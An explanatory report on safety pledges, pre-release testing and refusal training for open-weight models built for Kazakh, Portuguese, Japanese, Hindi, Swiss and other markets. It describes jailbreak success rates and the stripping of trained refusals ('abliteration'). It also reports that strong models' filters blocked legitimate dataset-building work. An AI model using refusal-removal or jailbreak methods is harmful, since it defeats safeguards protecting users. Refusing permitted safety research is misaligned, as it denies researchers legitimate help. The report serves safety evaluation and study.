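# Safety and responsible-use commitments in the release of open-weight language models for non-English markets

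## What is a language-specific open-weight model, and who releases one?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A current model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned. Most people use a model as a service, where a company keeps the weights on its own computers and sends back answers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run or change the model. The term covers only the weights. Some developers also publish their training data and code, but many do not.

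A language-specific model is built or adapted mainly to serve one language, or the languages of one country or region. The usual argument for making one is that the large international models learn mostly from English. European Portuguese has the further problem that much more of the available text is in Brazilian Portuguese. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes removing every web address ending in ".br" from the data for Amália, a model for Portugal. Other developers have released models for Kazakh, Japanese, German and the languages of India. Governments support several of these as sovereign models, meaning national alternatives to foreign ones.

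Along with the weights, developers publish safety statements covering what they trained the model to refuse, what users may not do with it, and who is responsible for the results.

### From base model to chat model

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which only continues text and may answer a question with more questions. Further training on example requests and good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which does what a user asks. Models learn refusal, or declining harmful requests, mostly in this later stage, so a base model released on its own usually has little or no trained refusal. The German consortium behind Soofi S released a base model first and announced dialogue versions for later, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*.

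A model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely. A model that refused everything would score a perfect zero but be useless, so testers also measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Koto, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*, tested their Kazakh model for both, using harmful questions such as how to make a gun silencer and harmless ones such as what the model thinks of "Top Gun".

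Developers often report the share of safe answers instead. For Sherkala-Chat, that share was 91.9% in Kazakh, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. About a third of the 3,786 Kazakh questions were harmless, so the remaining 8.1% is not an attack success rate.

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the requests to a model or its answers. It is not part of the main model's weights, so it protects a deployer (a person or organisation that puts a downloaded model into use) only once the deployer installs it. Guard models are also used in training. The Amália team used Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to search an existing dataset for unsafe or controversial prompts paired with safe responses.

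A model card is the page published with a model that describes its use, training, tests and limits. Cards vary a great deal. The card for an Indian model, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, is mostly benchmark scores and code for running the model, and has no section on risks. Amália's card, amalia-llm's *AMALIA 9B 0626 SFT*, has long sections on out-of-scope uses and on the risks the consortium identified.

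### Two ways to build one

Sarvam AI, for example, trained Sarvam-105B from scratch, meaning that it didn't start from an earlier model. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company used 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that a substantial share of the multilingual text was in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. The company trained the model in India on computers provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission. It argues that building every stage itself gave it direct control over data quality and how the model's abilities developed, which it considers a core requirement for a sovereign system.

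The alternative is continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on new text. Koto and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 45.3 billion more tokens: 19.45 billion in Kazakh, the same amount in English, and 6.4 billion in Russian and Turkish. That is less than a two-hundredth of the text used to train Sarvam-105B, and needing less text is the method's main attraction for a language with little written material online. They included English because a model trained only on new material tends to lose earlier abilities. In trial runs, reducing the English share hurt the model's English without improving its Kazakh much.

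A model made this way inherits a good deal from its base:

- The architecture and the starting weights, with whatever knowledge and bias they hold. Koto and colleagues note that the exact composition of Llama's pretraining data is unknown. They can describe the text they added, but not the much larger body of text that came before it.
- The vocabulary. Llama's original one broke Kazakh words into 4.73 pieces on average. The team enlarged it by a quarter and brought the figure down to 2.04, which roughly halves the computation needed for the same text.
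- The format in which the model receives conversations, which for Sherkala-Chat is Meta's own.
- Often some licence terms as well.

A language-specific model inherits refusals only if the model it was built from already had them. Sherkala's developers started from the base version of Llama, so they had to do their own safety training. The Japanese project Qwen3 Swallow continues the training of Alibaba's Qwen3. According to the Swallow team's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), the 8-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions start from base models, while the 32-billion version starts from a model that Alibaba had already trained to answer users. Alibaba had not released the base model at that size. The 32-billion version therefore started with any refusals Alibaba had trained into it, though 200 billion tokens of further training may have weakened or changed them. The three versions may differ in what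 they refuse, even though they share a name and a developer.

Models can also inherit behavior less visibly, through training examples generated by other models. The Swallow team used GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to generate responses for its training data. The Amália team used Google's Gemma 3 to generate answers in European Portuguese. A developer that starts from a domestic base model, or from scratch, can therefore still pass on some of a foreign model's behavior.

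The same developer can use both methods. Sarvam AI's earlier Sarvam-M, from May 2025, has the architecture of Mistral Small, a French model, according to NVIDIA (2025). Amália extends EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages, so "foreign" does not describe its base well.

### Who the developers are

Some developers of these models are companies, such as Sarvam AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. In October 2026, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a German and English model for government and regulated industries. German makes up 21.3% of its pretraining text, according to TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026). *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (Kumar, 2026) describes the model as trained from scratch on infrastructure in Germany and Finland.

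Qwen3 Swallow comes from a university group: two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo, working with a national research institute, AIST.

A state-backed consortium developed Amália. NOVA FCT's *AMALIA* (2026) reports around 60 researchers and 5.5 million euros of initial funding from Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan, and the prime minister attended the launch. Public institutions also developed Switzerland's Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) names them as two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Apertus was trained on more than 1,800 languages, so it is not strictly language-specific, but it belongs here as a national model. Those languages include Swiss German and Romansh, according to the organisers of Hack Apertus, a series of programming events.

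Developers do not always fit neatly into these categories. Sarvam AI is a private company, but it trained on public computing resources, and the Indian government's model platform, AIKosh, carries its weights under the entry *sarvam-105b* (2026). The Swallow team lists several Japanese public programmes among its funders. A university and a company in the United Arab Emirates developed Sherkala-Chat, a Kazakh model, with the chip maker Cerebras, so its developers are not Kazakh institutions. Ownership can also change. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* announces the companies' plan to combine Aleph Alpha, Kolibri's maker, with Cohere of Canada.

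| Model | Main languages | Starting point | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherkala-Chat | Kazakh | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | March 2025 | Koto and colleagues |
| Qwen3 Swallow | Japanese | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | Swallow team |
| Sarvam-105B | 22 Indian languages | From scratch | March 2026 | Sarvam AI |
| Amália | European Portuguese | EuroLLM-9B | July 2026 | amalia-llm |
| Apertus 1.5 | Over 1,800 languages | Apertus 1.0 | July 2026 | Hack Apertus |
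| Kolibri | German, English | From scratch | October 2026 | Kumar |

### Why they open the weights, and why they cannot close them again

The most practical reason developers give is confidentiality. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its documents to anyone, and the Swallow team and Aleph Alpha both advertise this. EPFL reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino uses an in-house service based on Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. A related reason is that others can adapt the model. The Amália consortium expects other developers to fine-tune its model, that is, train it a little further for their own purposes, and names public-sector applications as an example. Koto and colleagues hope to encourage research and applications for Kazakh speakers.

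The state-backed projects stress sovereignty most. The ministers at Amália's launch spoke of the sovereignty of language, culture and citizens' data. Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association, quoted by Fraunhofer IIS, wants businesses to build on Soofi without depending permanently on particular non-European models. Ermisch (2026) also cites control over costs in *AI made in Germany*.

The sovereignty argument is stronger for some of these models than for others. Even an adapted foreign model gives some independence, because a team that has downloaded Llama or Qwen3 can keep using that copy whatever Meta or Alibaba does next. But a team adapting the next generation depends on what those companies release. The Swallow team, for example, had to build its 32-billion-parameter version on what Alibaba had chosen to publish.

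A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Sarvam AI offers its larger model both as a service, through its assistant Indus, and as a downloadable file. On the service, the company can correct a fault for every user at once, add a filter or close an account. It cannot do any of this to a file on someone else's computer. If it stopped offering the weights, existing copies would still work and their owners could share them. If it released an improved version, only the people who chose to install it would benefit.

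Copies also spread quickly. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, showed 19,440 downloads of Sarvam-105B in one month and five quantized versions, which are compressed copies that need less memory. Known deployments are a better measure of use than downloads. For Apertus, Liip's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* reports that the project's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative versions, including one from Singapore's SEA-LION project. Confidentiality makes on-premises use attractive, but it also leaves developers with no routine way to see who is running their model or for what.

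### Four kinds of statement

Developers can't control much of what happens to an open-weight model after release, so what they say at release matters a lot. Developers and commentators tend to use "commitments" for four kinds of statement that bind different people and need different evidence.

A promise about future conduct commits the developer to something that can be checked later. The Soofi consortium said it would publish documentation on its training methods and data preparation. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium had reached version 3.0 of its pretraining report by July 2026 and had documented a contamination incident there. (Contamination usually means that test material has got into the training data, which inflates scores.) Promises vary in firmness. The Apertus team "plans" regular updates over the coming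 years, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to repair a dangerous fault.

Some safety statements describe work already done. Sarvam AI, for example, writes that it developed a safety dataset covering both standard and India-specific risks, and trained the model on it. This may be accurate, but showing that the training worked requires test results, preferably from someone other than the developer. Developers often use the language of promises when reporting completed work. Koto and colleagues introduce their safety training as part of a "commitment to responsible AI development", though the sentence describes training they had already finished.

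A condition on use restricts a model's users rather than its developer. For example, the Amália consortium writes that the model "must not be used to intentionally produce" harmful, abusive or discriminatory content. The effect of such a condition depends on whether the licence makes it legally binding and whether the developer could detect a breach.

In a disclaimer on the same card, the consortium states that responsibility for the outputs and outcomes of any application "lies exclusively with the applications' authors", though a court might not agree.

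Advice to deployers is harder to classify. Koto and colleagues strongly advise users to run additional safety evaluations before deploying Sherkala-Chat, and the Amália consortium recommends guardrails suited to each application. Such advice is sensible, and probably unavoidable for a general-purpose model, since the developer cannot test for every use. But it binds no one, and in practice it works much like a disclaimer, leaving the remaining safety work to the deployer, who may have less money and expertise than the developer.

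## What do developers promise about misuse, and what do they test before release?

Some developers of language-specific models have signed voluntary international safety pledges. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included G42 of Abu Dhabi, whose group released the Arabic model Jais; Naver, the Korean internet company behind HyperCLOVA X; and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, a partly different group, including Sarvam AI and the Indian project BharatGen, made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

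### What the signatories promised

The Seoul pledge is more demanding. Each company promised to assess its models' risks, including before deployment, and to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised that by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this.

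The pledge's definitions leave it with little force for the models discussed here. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers "frontier AI models or systems only", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models. An 8-billion-parameter model for Arabic or Korean almost certainly falls outside that definition, so a signatory could release one with no risk assessment and not break the pledge. The commitments also include security controls for unreleased weights, but no specific rule on when a company may publish weights.

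The focus of the AI summits shifted from existential risk at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi in 2026, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The first New Delhi commitment is about sharing anonymised data on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

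The second commitment covers multilingual evaluation, though accounts differ on how firmly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) as a recognition of the need to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it a clear but nonbinding requirement to test models in several languages. An Indian government summary (NeGD, 2026) mentions only a pledge to develop multilingual and inclusive AI, which a company could meet by releasing a Hindi model it had barely tested. None of these accounts mentions a threshold for withholding a model.

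The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, alongside large American companies. The list, which may be incomplete, omits G42, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute. Sarvam AI and BharatGen were not among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul. The Gulf and Korean developers therefore appear to have promised thresholds, while the Indian ones promised multilingual testing. Cohere is on both lists, which could matter for the German model Kolibri if Cohere combines with Aleph Alpha as planned.

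### The frameworks that G42 and Naver published

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. The list includes G42, Naver and Cohere, but not the Technology Innovation Institute, which had agreed in Seoul to publish a framework by a deadline that had passed ten months earlier.

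G42's framework sets two capability thresholds, one for biological weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps to design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. Depending on the risk, G42 applies one of four levels of deployment safeguards and one of four levels of security for the weights. According to G42's published summary, open-source release is possible at the lowest security level, for models with no significant security risks.

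This is a sensible way to decide when to open a model, since G42 can guarantee safeguards such as real-time monitoring and prompt filtering only on a service it runs. But the summary doesn't name any model that G42 has assessed, so it's unclear whether Jais or any other open release went through the process. G42 also promised annual external reviews and a transparency report when it announced the framework in February 2025, and those would be the natural places to find out.

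Naver has published two quite different frameworks. Its *AI Safety Framework* (2024) covers loss of control, which it defines as AI severely disempowering humanity, and misuse, with biochemical weapons as its example. Naver aimed to review its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. The framework sets out when to test, but not what result would count as a failure. METR lists nine companies whose frameworks have capability thresholds, and Naver is not among them.

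Naver's options for dealing with misuse in 2024 ranged from deploying a system and monitoring it, to opening it only to authorised users, to not deploying it. Monitoring and restricted access both depend on Naver controlling the running system. That August, NAVER (2024) acknowledged that the open-source availability of frontier capabilities was an obstacle to monitoring.

The current version, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), is about services. It classifies risks by whom they affect (users, the public or the "AI service ecosystem") and by what they threaten (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). It does not mention weapons, loss of control, capability thresholds or open-weight releases. Naver attributes the change partly to its growing practice of combining its own models with other companies' models in one product. Focusing on services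 is reasonable for a shopping assistant, but it leaves out people who download a Naver model and run it themselves.

The Seoul signatories are allowed to change their approach if they explain why, and Naver has explained its move to services. Naver also reports that it reclassified the earlier misuse risks, so weapons could still fall under the category of protecting the public's life and safety. No category in the new version obviously replaces loss of control.

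Cohere's framework, as METR summarises it, covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code. It has no capability thresholds.

### What the Apertus team tested

The Swiss institutions behind Apertus were not among the Seoul signatories, but they have published a detailed account of their pre-release testing. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual evaluation of every release candidate, which could block the release. The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is a lower-resource language (one with less text available for training), has a different alphabet and has notable use in Switzerland.

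For scenarios with a malicious user, the team also tested "abliterated" copies, from which it had removed the trained refusals. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model after release, so testing only the refusals would reveal little about the danger.

| Category | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Without refusals, realistic-looking but insufficient instructions, with nothing beyond what is on the web |
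| Dual-use and insurgency knowledge | Nothing useful, with or without refusals |
| Information operations | No text that escaped common free detectors of AI writing |
| Child sexual abuse | Much better refusal than Apertus 1.0, and similar to other open models of its size |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Limited usefulness, well below common open-weight models |
| Instructions hidden in images | None followed |
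| Disinformation | Little repetition of known false narratives |
| Health advice | Consistent warnings about harmful advice, except in Serbian |
| Defamation of private people | Mostly refusals or disclaimers; near-universal rejection of an invented lawsuit, except in Serbian |

Three outside organisations had early access to the model. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested how useful it was for cyberattacks, the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk, and Spiez Lab, a federal laboratory, had access to assess weapons risks. The report summarises Orange's findings but gives none from Spiez Lab, so readers have only the team's own judgement on weapons risks. The team keeps its test criteria private because they could help an attacker, but offers the full review on request.

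Xu and colleagues describe limited capability, rather than training to refuse, as the main defence against malicious misuse. Their benchmark results are consistent with this. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals).

The weapons test was also narrower than its title suggests. The scenario was an attacker of moderate skill working at home, and the team excluded biological and nuclear weapons because of the equipment and materials they require. The team considers such tests important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized one, which may well be right. Still, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift" in biology, meaning help that substantially reduces the expertise,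 resources or time a low-skilled attacker needs. G42's biological threshold is of this kind, but the Apertus evaluation doesn't test for such uplift directly.

The Serbian results are the most relevant to other language-specific models. The model was weaker on health advice and defamation in Serbian, and it refused weapons requests less often. The lower refusal rate probably matters little, since the model had no useful weapons information to give. The weaker health advice matters more because it could harm ordinary users who ask in good faith.

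### Does a weaker model add any danger?

The Apertus team released the model despite its Serbian results on health and defamation because it did better than other commonly used open-weight models. This is a version of the marginal-risk argument, which holds that a model weaker than those already public adds little danger because a malicious user would pick a stronger one.

Two METR templates for company safety policies contain more formal versions. In the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, the conditions for treating a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk include that its general ability is behind the frontier of, for example, early 2024, that it scores far below that generation's best models on tests of dangerous skills, and that its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) waives the requirement to protect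 weights if the model is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market.

The result of a safety test depends heavily on the baseline. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures added harm relative to a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous one released last month. A comparison with other open models becomes more lenient with every release, but there is a good reason for it, since withholding a weak model prevents little harm if people can already download a strong one. The Apertus team used what is available on the web as its baseline for weapons, and compared the model with other open models on child sexual abuse, cybersecurity, health advice and defamation.

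**Weapons knowledge.** The argument is fairly strong here, because chemistry is the same in every language and an attacker can translate a stronger model's answers. The Apertus team's figures partly support it. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the larger Apertus 1.5 scored 56.7%, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size and already public, scored 57.1%. But the smaller Apertus scored 53.5%, above the two other small open models in the comparison (49.8% and 45.8%). A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is weaker in general also has less hazardous knowledge. WMDP measures only knowledge, which is just part of what an attacker needs.

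The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a model's risk depends on how much it lets someone do that they otherwise couldn't, but it adds two complications. Some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, so a test in English may understate what a model can provide. How dangerous a given answer is also depends on the country, for example on how well the authorities control access to biological materials. Both are reasons to test in the local language, but on present evidence a small Kazakh or Portuguese model would probably add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

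**Fraud and election disinformation.** The argument is much weaker for these harms. Writing a scam message or a false story about a candidate requires no rare knowledge, but the text has to sound local. The usual reason for building a language-specific model is that international models handle the language badly. If so, the release gives swindlers as well as schools a new source of fluent local text. A developer can't easily claim both that its model writes the language far better than the alternatives and that it gives a local fraudster nothing new.

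How much a new model adds to the risk of misuse varies by language, and the Apertus team's translation tests give a rough idea. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. From German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1, while EuroLLM 22B, a larger open model, scored 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B scored 0. From English into Hindi, Apertus scored 69.5 and EuroLLM 75.9. These scores suggest that Apertus would be much more useful than EuroLLM for writing scams in Romansh, but no more useful in Hindi. Few people speak Romansh, which limits the damage. The comparison leaves out the strongest models, and translation quality is only a proxy for skill at deception.

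None of the organisations above explicitly makes this argument about fraud. The Frontier Model Forum and Naver come closest. The Forum argues that harm depends on local institutions and norms, and Naver wrote in 2024 that local circumstances affect a model's safety as well as its performance. Naver proposed benchmarks for the risks specific to each culture.

The Apertus evaluation covers this area thinly. The team tested information operations in several languages with little training text, but measured whether free detectors could recognise the output as AI-written. Most people reading social media don't run a detector, so text that a detector would flag could still fool them. The team did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. It says its evaluation of nonviolent crimes, which would include most fraud, was minimal because the law differs between countries. A developer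 serving a single country would have less of this problem and could write its tests around that country's laws, banks and electoral system.

### What a multilingual test of severe risks should include

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 concerns CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and advanced cyberattacks. It is aimed at frontier developers, but much of its advice applies to any model that people will use mainly in one language:

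- A baseline in the same language. Testers should compare what people can do with the model and without it, where "without it" means searching the web and reference works in that language. The forum prefers studies with human participants to fixed lists of questions.
- Testers who are native speakers and also know the field. Fluency alone won't tell someone whether an answer about a pathogen is correct.
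- Prompts written in the language from the start. Translated English prompts can shift in meaning, and they miss harms with no English equivalent. The tests should also include the ways people actually write, such as mixing two languages or spelling one in another's alphabet.
- A separate check of automated judges in each language. In a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages, automated judges and human experts disagreed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Sherkala-Chat's safety score in Kazakh also came from an automated judge.
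- Results broken down by language, type of harm and method of attack, with any disagreement between raters. A single average can hide a failure like the Serbian one.
- Test questions that stay private and change regularly, so that they don't end up in training data.

The Apertus evaluation meets some of these standards. The team kept its criteria private, brought in outside specialists and reported where Serbian differed. But it did not give figures by language for the manual tests, or say whether native speakers with weapons expertise carried out the Serbian ones. The evaluation also covered only five languages, though the model was trained on more than 1,800. The forum accepts that nobody can test every language in depth, and suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety standard for the rest. It wants jailbreaks tested in more languages,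 because an attacker can choose whichever language works best.

All this is expensive, and few people have both the language and the weapons expertise. The forum proposes that national AI safety institutes bring these experts together and provide secure facilities, which would suit a university group or a small company better than building its own. It also advises testing the model and the finished product separately, to find out where a failure comes from. When someone else builds the product on open weights, the product test is up to that deployer.

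## How do developers train a model to refuse harmful requests in its own language?

To teach a model to refuse, developers usually collect harmful requests, pair each one with a safe response, and train the model to respond the same way. Most public collections of these examples are in English, so a model for another language, such as Kazakh or Hindi, often has to apply what it learned in English to requests in that language.

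How well this works varies a lot between models. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) sent harmful prompts to open models in English and eight other languages. Google's Gemma 2 9B responded safely to 95.8% of them in English and 95.2% in the other languages. A small NVIDIA model, Nemotron Nano 4B, responded safely to 97.1% in English but only 67.3% in the other languages. A developer who compared only the English results would have chosen Nemotron, the less safe model outside English.

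### Why there is so little to train on

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. It excluded 28% as unrelated to safety. Among the rest, English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language.

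The gap widened mostly because the whole field grew quickly. By the survey's counts, papers covering other languages made up 1 of 7 in 2020 and 35 of 153 in 2024, so their share did not fall. But 35 papers a year is very few for all the world's other languages, and most of these papers cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Such a broad study can report a score for Afrikaans but will rarely explain the failures behind it.

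Averages across languages can also hide failures. Yong and colleagues reanalysed published results for Vicuna, an early open chat model, which averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness over ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. Companies often say little about safety in different languages. Of 24 top-ranked models that came with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in several languages.

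Safety data in other languages is also hard to produce. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, point out that hiring native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive. Developers can ask a strong language model to write or translate the harmful prompts instead, but the safeguards on strong models tend to make them refuse. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 for writing extra prompts for *IndoSafety*, an Indonesian dataset, but found that the models' safety filters blocked the work and used a less capable model.

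### Harms that exist only locally

Machine translation can produce a lot of data quickly, but the content stays foreign. Azmi and colleagues translated two English safety datasets into Indonesian and checked a sample of 100 prompts. One dataset read badly, and the other had little local relevance. A native speaker then edited the prompts, for example by replacing "Africans" with "Papuans" and the American social security number with the NIK, Indonesia's national identity number.

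Editing can't supply harms that were never in the English data. The team therefore added categories of its own, including:

- distortions of Pancasila, Indonesia's founding philosophy, to justify discrimination or violence
- insults to local religions and interference with their rituals
- claims that supernatural practices are scientifically proven

On disputed historical events, the team expects a model to answer rather than refuse, saying that several interpretations exist and that none is officially settled. Other choices are openly political, such as the dataset's treatment of advocacy for regional separatism as a harm that a model should refuse to produce, which some people in Papua would dispute.

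Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 of the local prompts by hand, used a language model to expand them to 1,042, and checked every result. The edited translations brought the total to 2,514. They set aside 500 prompts for testing and used the other 2,014, with safe responses written by GPT-4o, to train Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asian languages. The training prompts were all in standard Indonesian, while the test also covered colloquial Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. They report that the training significantly improved safety with no loss on ordinary tasks.

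This is encouraging for small developers, since 2,014 examples is a modest number. An earlier Indonesian model, Cendol, had only 187. However, the training and test prompts came from the same pool, so the improvement may be smaller on harms the team didn't think of.

### Does adaptation damage refusals the model already has?

Continued pretraining could weaken any refusal behavior a model inherits from its base model, because the new text is web pages and books rather than conversations in which someone declines a request.

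In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained two instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models further on 200 million tokens in each of five languages (Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo) and measured how much chat ability the models lost. Training all the weights reduced English chat and instruction-following scores by an average of 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 32.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Freezing the half of the weights they identified as most important for English reduced the losses to 5.9% and 4.7%. This method also did better on an English safety test than every alternative they tried.

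These losses are in following instructions, not in refusing harmful requests, although a model learns both in the same stage of training. The losses may be smaller in practice, because the team trained only on the new language, while Sherkala's developers mixed in an equal amount of English to limit forgetting.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) compares Llama 3 8B with two models made from it by continued pretraining, the Thai model Typhoon and a Nordic one. Jailbreaks succeeded against Llama 15.6% of the time, and two to three times as often against the adapted models. Continued pretraining may have weakened the models' refusals, or their developers may have done less safety training afterwards than Meta did. Comparing finished models can't separate these two possible causes.

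In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner before-and-after test, though of fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translate them into eight languages, then fine-tuned six small models on each language separately. They then gave every model 440 harmful prompts, in English and in its fine-tuning language.

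The results differed by model and language. After fine-tuning on harmless Portuguese text, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Fine-tuning the same model in languages other than English generally made it comply with fewer harmful prompts in English, so a developer testing only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer. The smallest Qwen3 model mostly complied less after fine-tuning, possibly because its overall quality had fallen. Changes in safety did not correspond to changes in general ability, so good scores on general benchmarks after fine-tuning are no evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests.

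The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. The training settings were also fairly aggressive, though the team found changes with gentler settings too. Even so, the sensible order is to adapt the model first, then do the safety training, and then test in the target language. The same applies to deployers, who can undo some of the developer's safety work by fine-tuning on their own harmless documents.

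### How Sherkala, Nanda and Sarvam were trained to refuse

Koto and colleagues give a detailed account of the safety data for Sherkala-Chat, the Kazakh model:

1. Five experts wrote about 1,200 seed prompts, some general and some specific to Kazakhstan.
2. Twenty outsourced annotators, helped by language models, expanded these into 50,000 more attack prompts. The collection covers over 100 categories of harm.
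3. The team applied eight known attack methods to disguise the harmful requests, which produced 100,000 attack prompts.
4. Annotators wrote 50,000 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, to discourage over-refusal.
5. The team machine-translated 100,000 English prompts and responses into Kazakh. It also had GPT-4o write new responses, specific to Kazakhstan, to the translated prompts.

The result was 200,000 Kazakh and 100,000 English examples. It isn't clear how many of them the released model was trained on, because a footnote mentions a random sample of 20,000 while the table of training data lists 99,981. Either way, safety examples were a small part of a training set with more than seven million ordinary examples.

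In Kazakh, 91.9% of Sherkala's responses were safe, the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model. KazLLM, a Kazakh model from another developer, scored 81.2%. The local safety data therefore brought Sherkala to the same score as Meta's general-purpose safety training, but no higher. Matching Llama still has some value because Sherkala writes much better Kazakh, and a model that can barely answer in a language will also give fewer answers that help someone do harm.

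The score is an imperfect measure of safety. GPT-4o wrote half of the Kazakh training responses and also judged the test, so it may have favoured responses like its own. It agreed with human annotators on 90.4% of a Kazakh sample, so small differences between models are meaningless, though the ten-point gap to KazLLM probably is not. The team also let a Kazakh response break one to three of the safety criteria before counting it as unsafe, because this matched human judgements better. The Kazakh and English scores are therefore not on the same scale. For topics specific to Kazakhstan, some criteria require the judge to take the country's official position, so the score partly measures political caution.

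*Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same procedure for two Hindi models with 10 and 87 billion parameters. The same three organisations developed them, and the numbers of experts, annotators, seed prompts and attack prompts are identical. This suggests that the two projects share core material and add local material to it. For Hindi, the local material includes a taxonomy of local harms, such as prejudice against particular Indian states, and native speakers checked the translations. The team used a random 20,000 of the 200,000 examples in the full safety dataset.

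The Nanda team tested its models on 1,055 risky questions and on 212 prompts that native speakers wrote by hand to catch culturally sensitive cases. On the larger set, Nanda-10B gave harmless responses 88.0% of the time in Hindi, about the same as Llama 3 8B Instruct (88.2%). On the handwritten prompts, it scored 89.3%, against 77.1% for Llama. One would expect this pattern if the local data taught the model about local harms and little else. But the difference on the handwritten set is about 26 prompts, and the same team built both the training data and the test.

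The 87-billion-parameter Nanda model beat others of its size on both tests, scoring 94.8% and 93.4%. Singh and colleagues write that the smaller Nanda model did too, but this isn't quite true, since Llama was slightly ahead on the larger set and NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter Hindi model scored 91.8% on the handwritten prompts. The scores count only harmless responses to risky questions, so they don't measure over-refusal.

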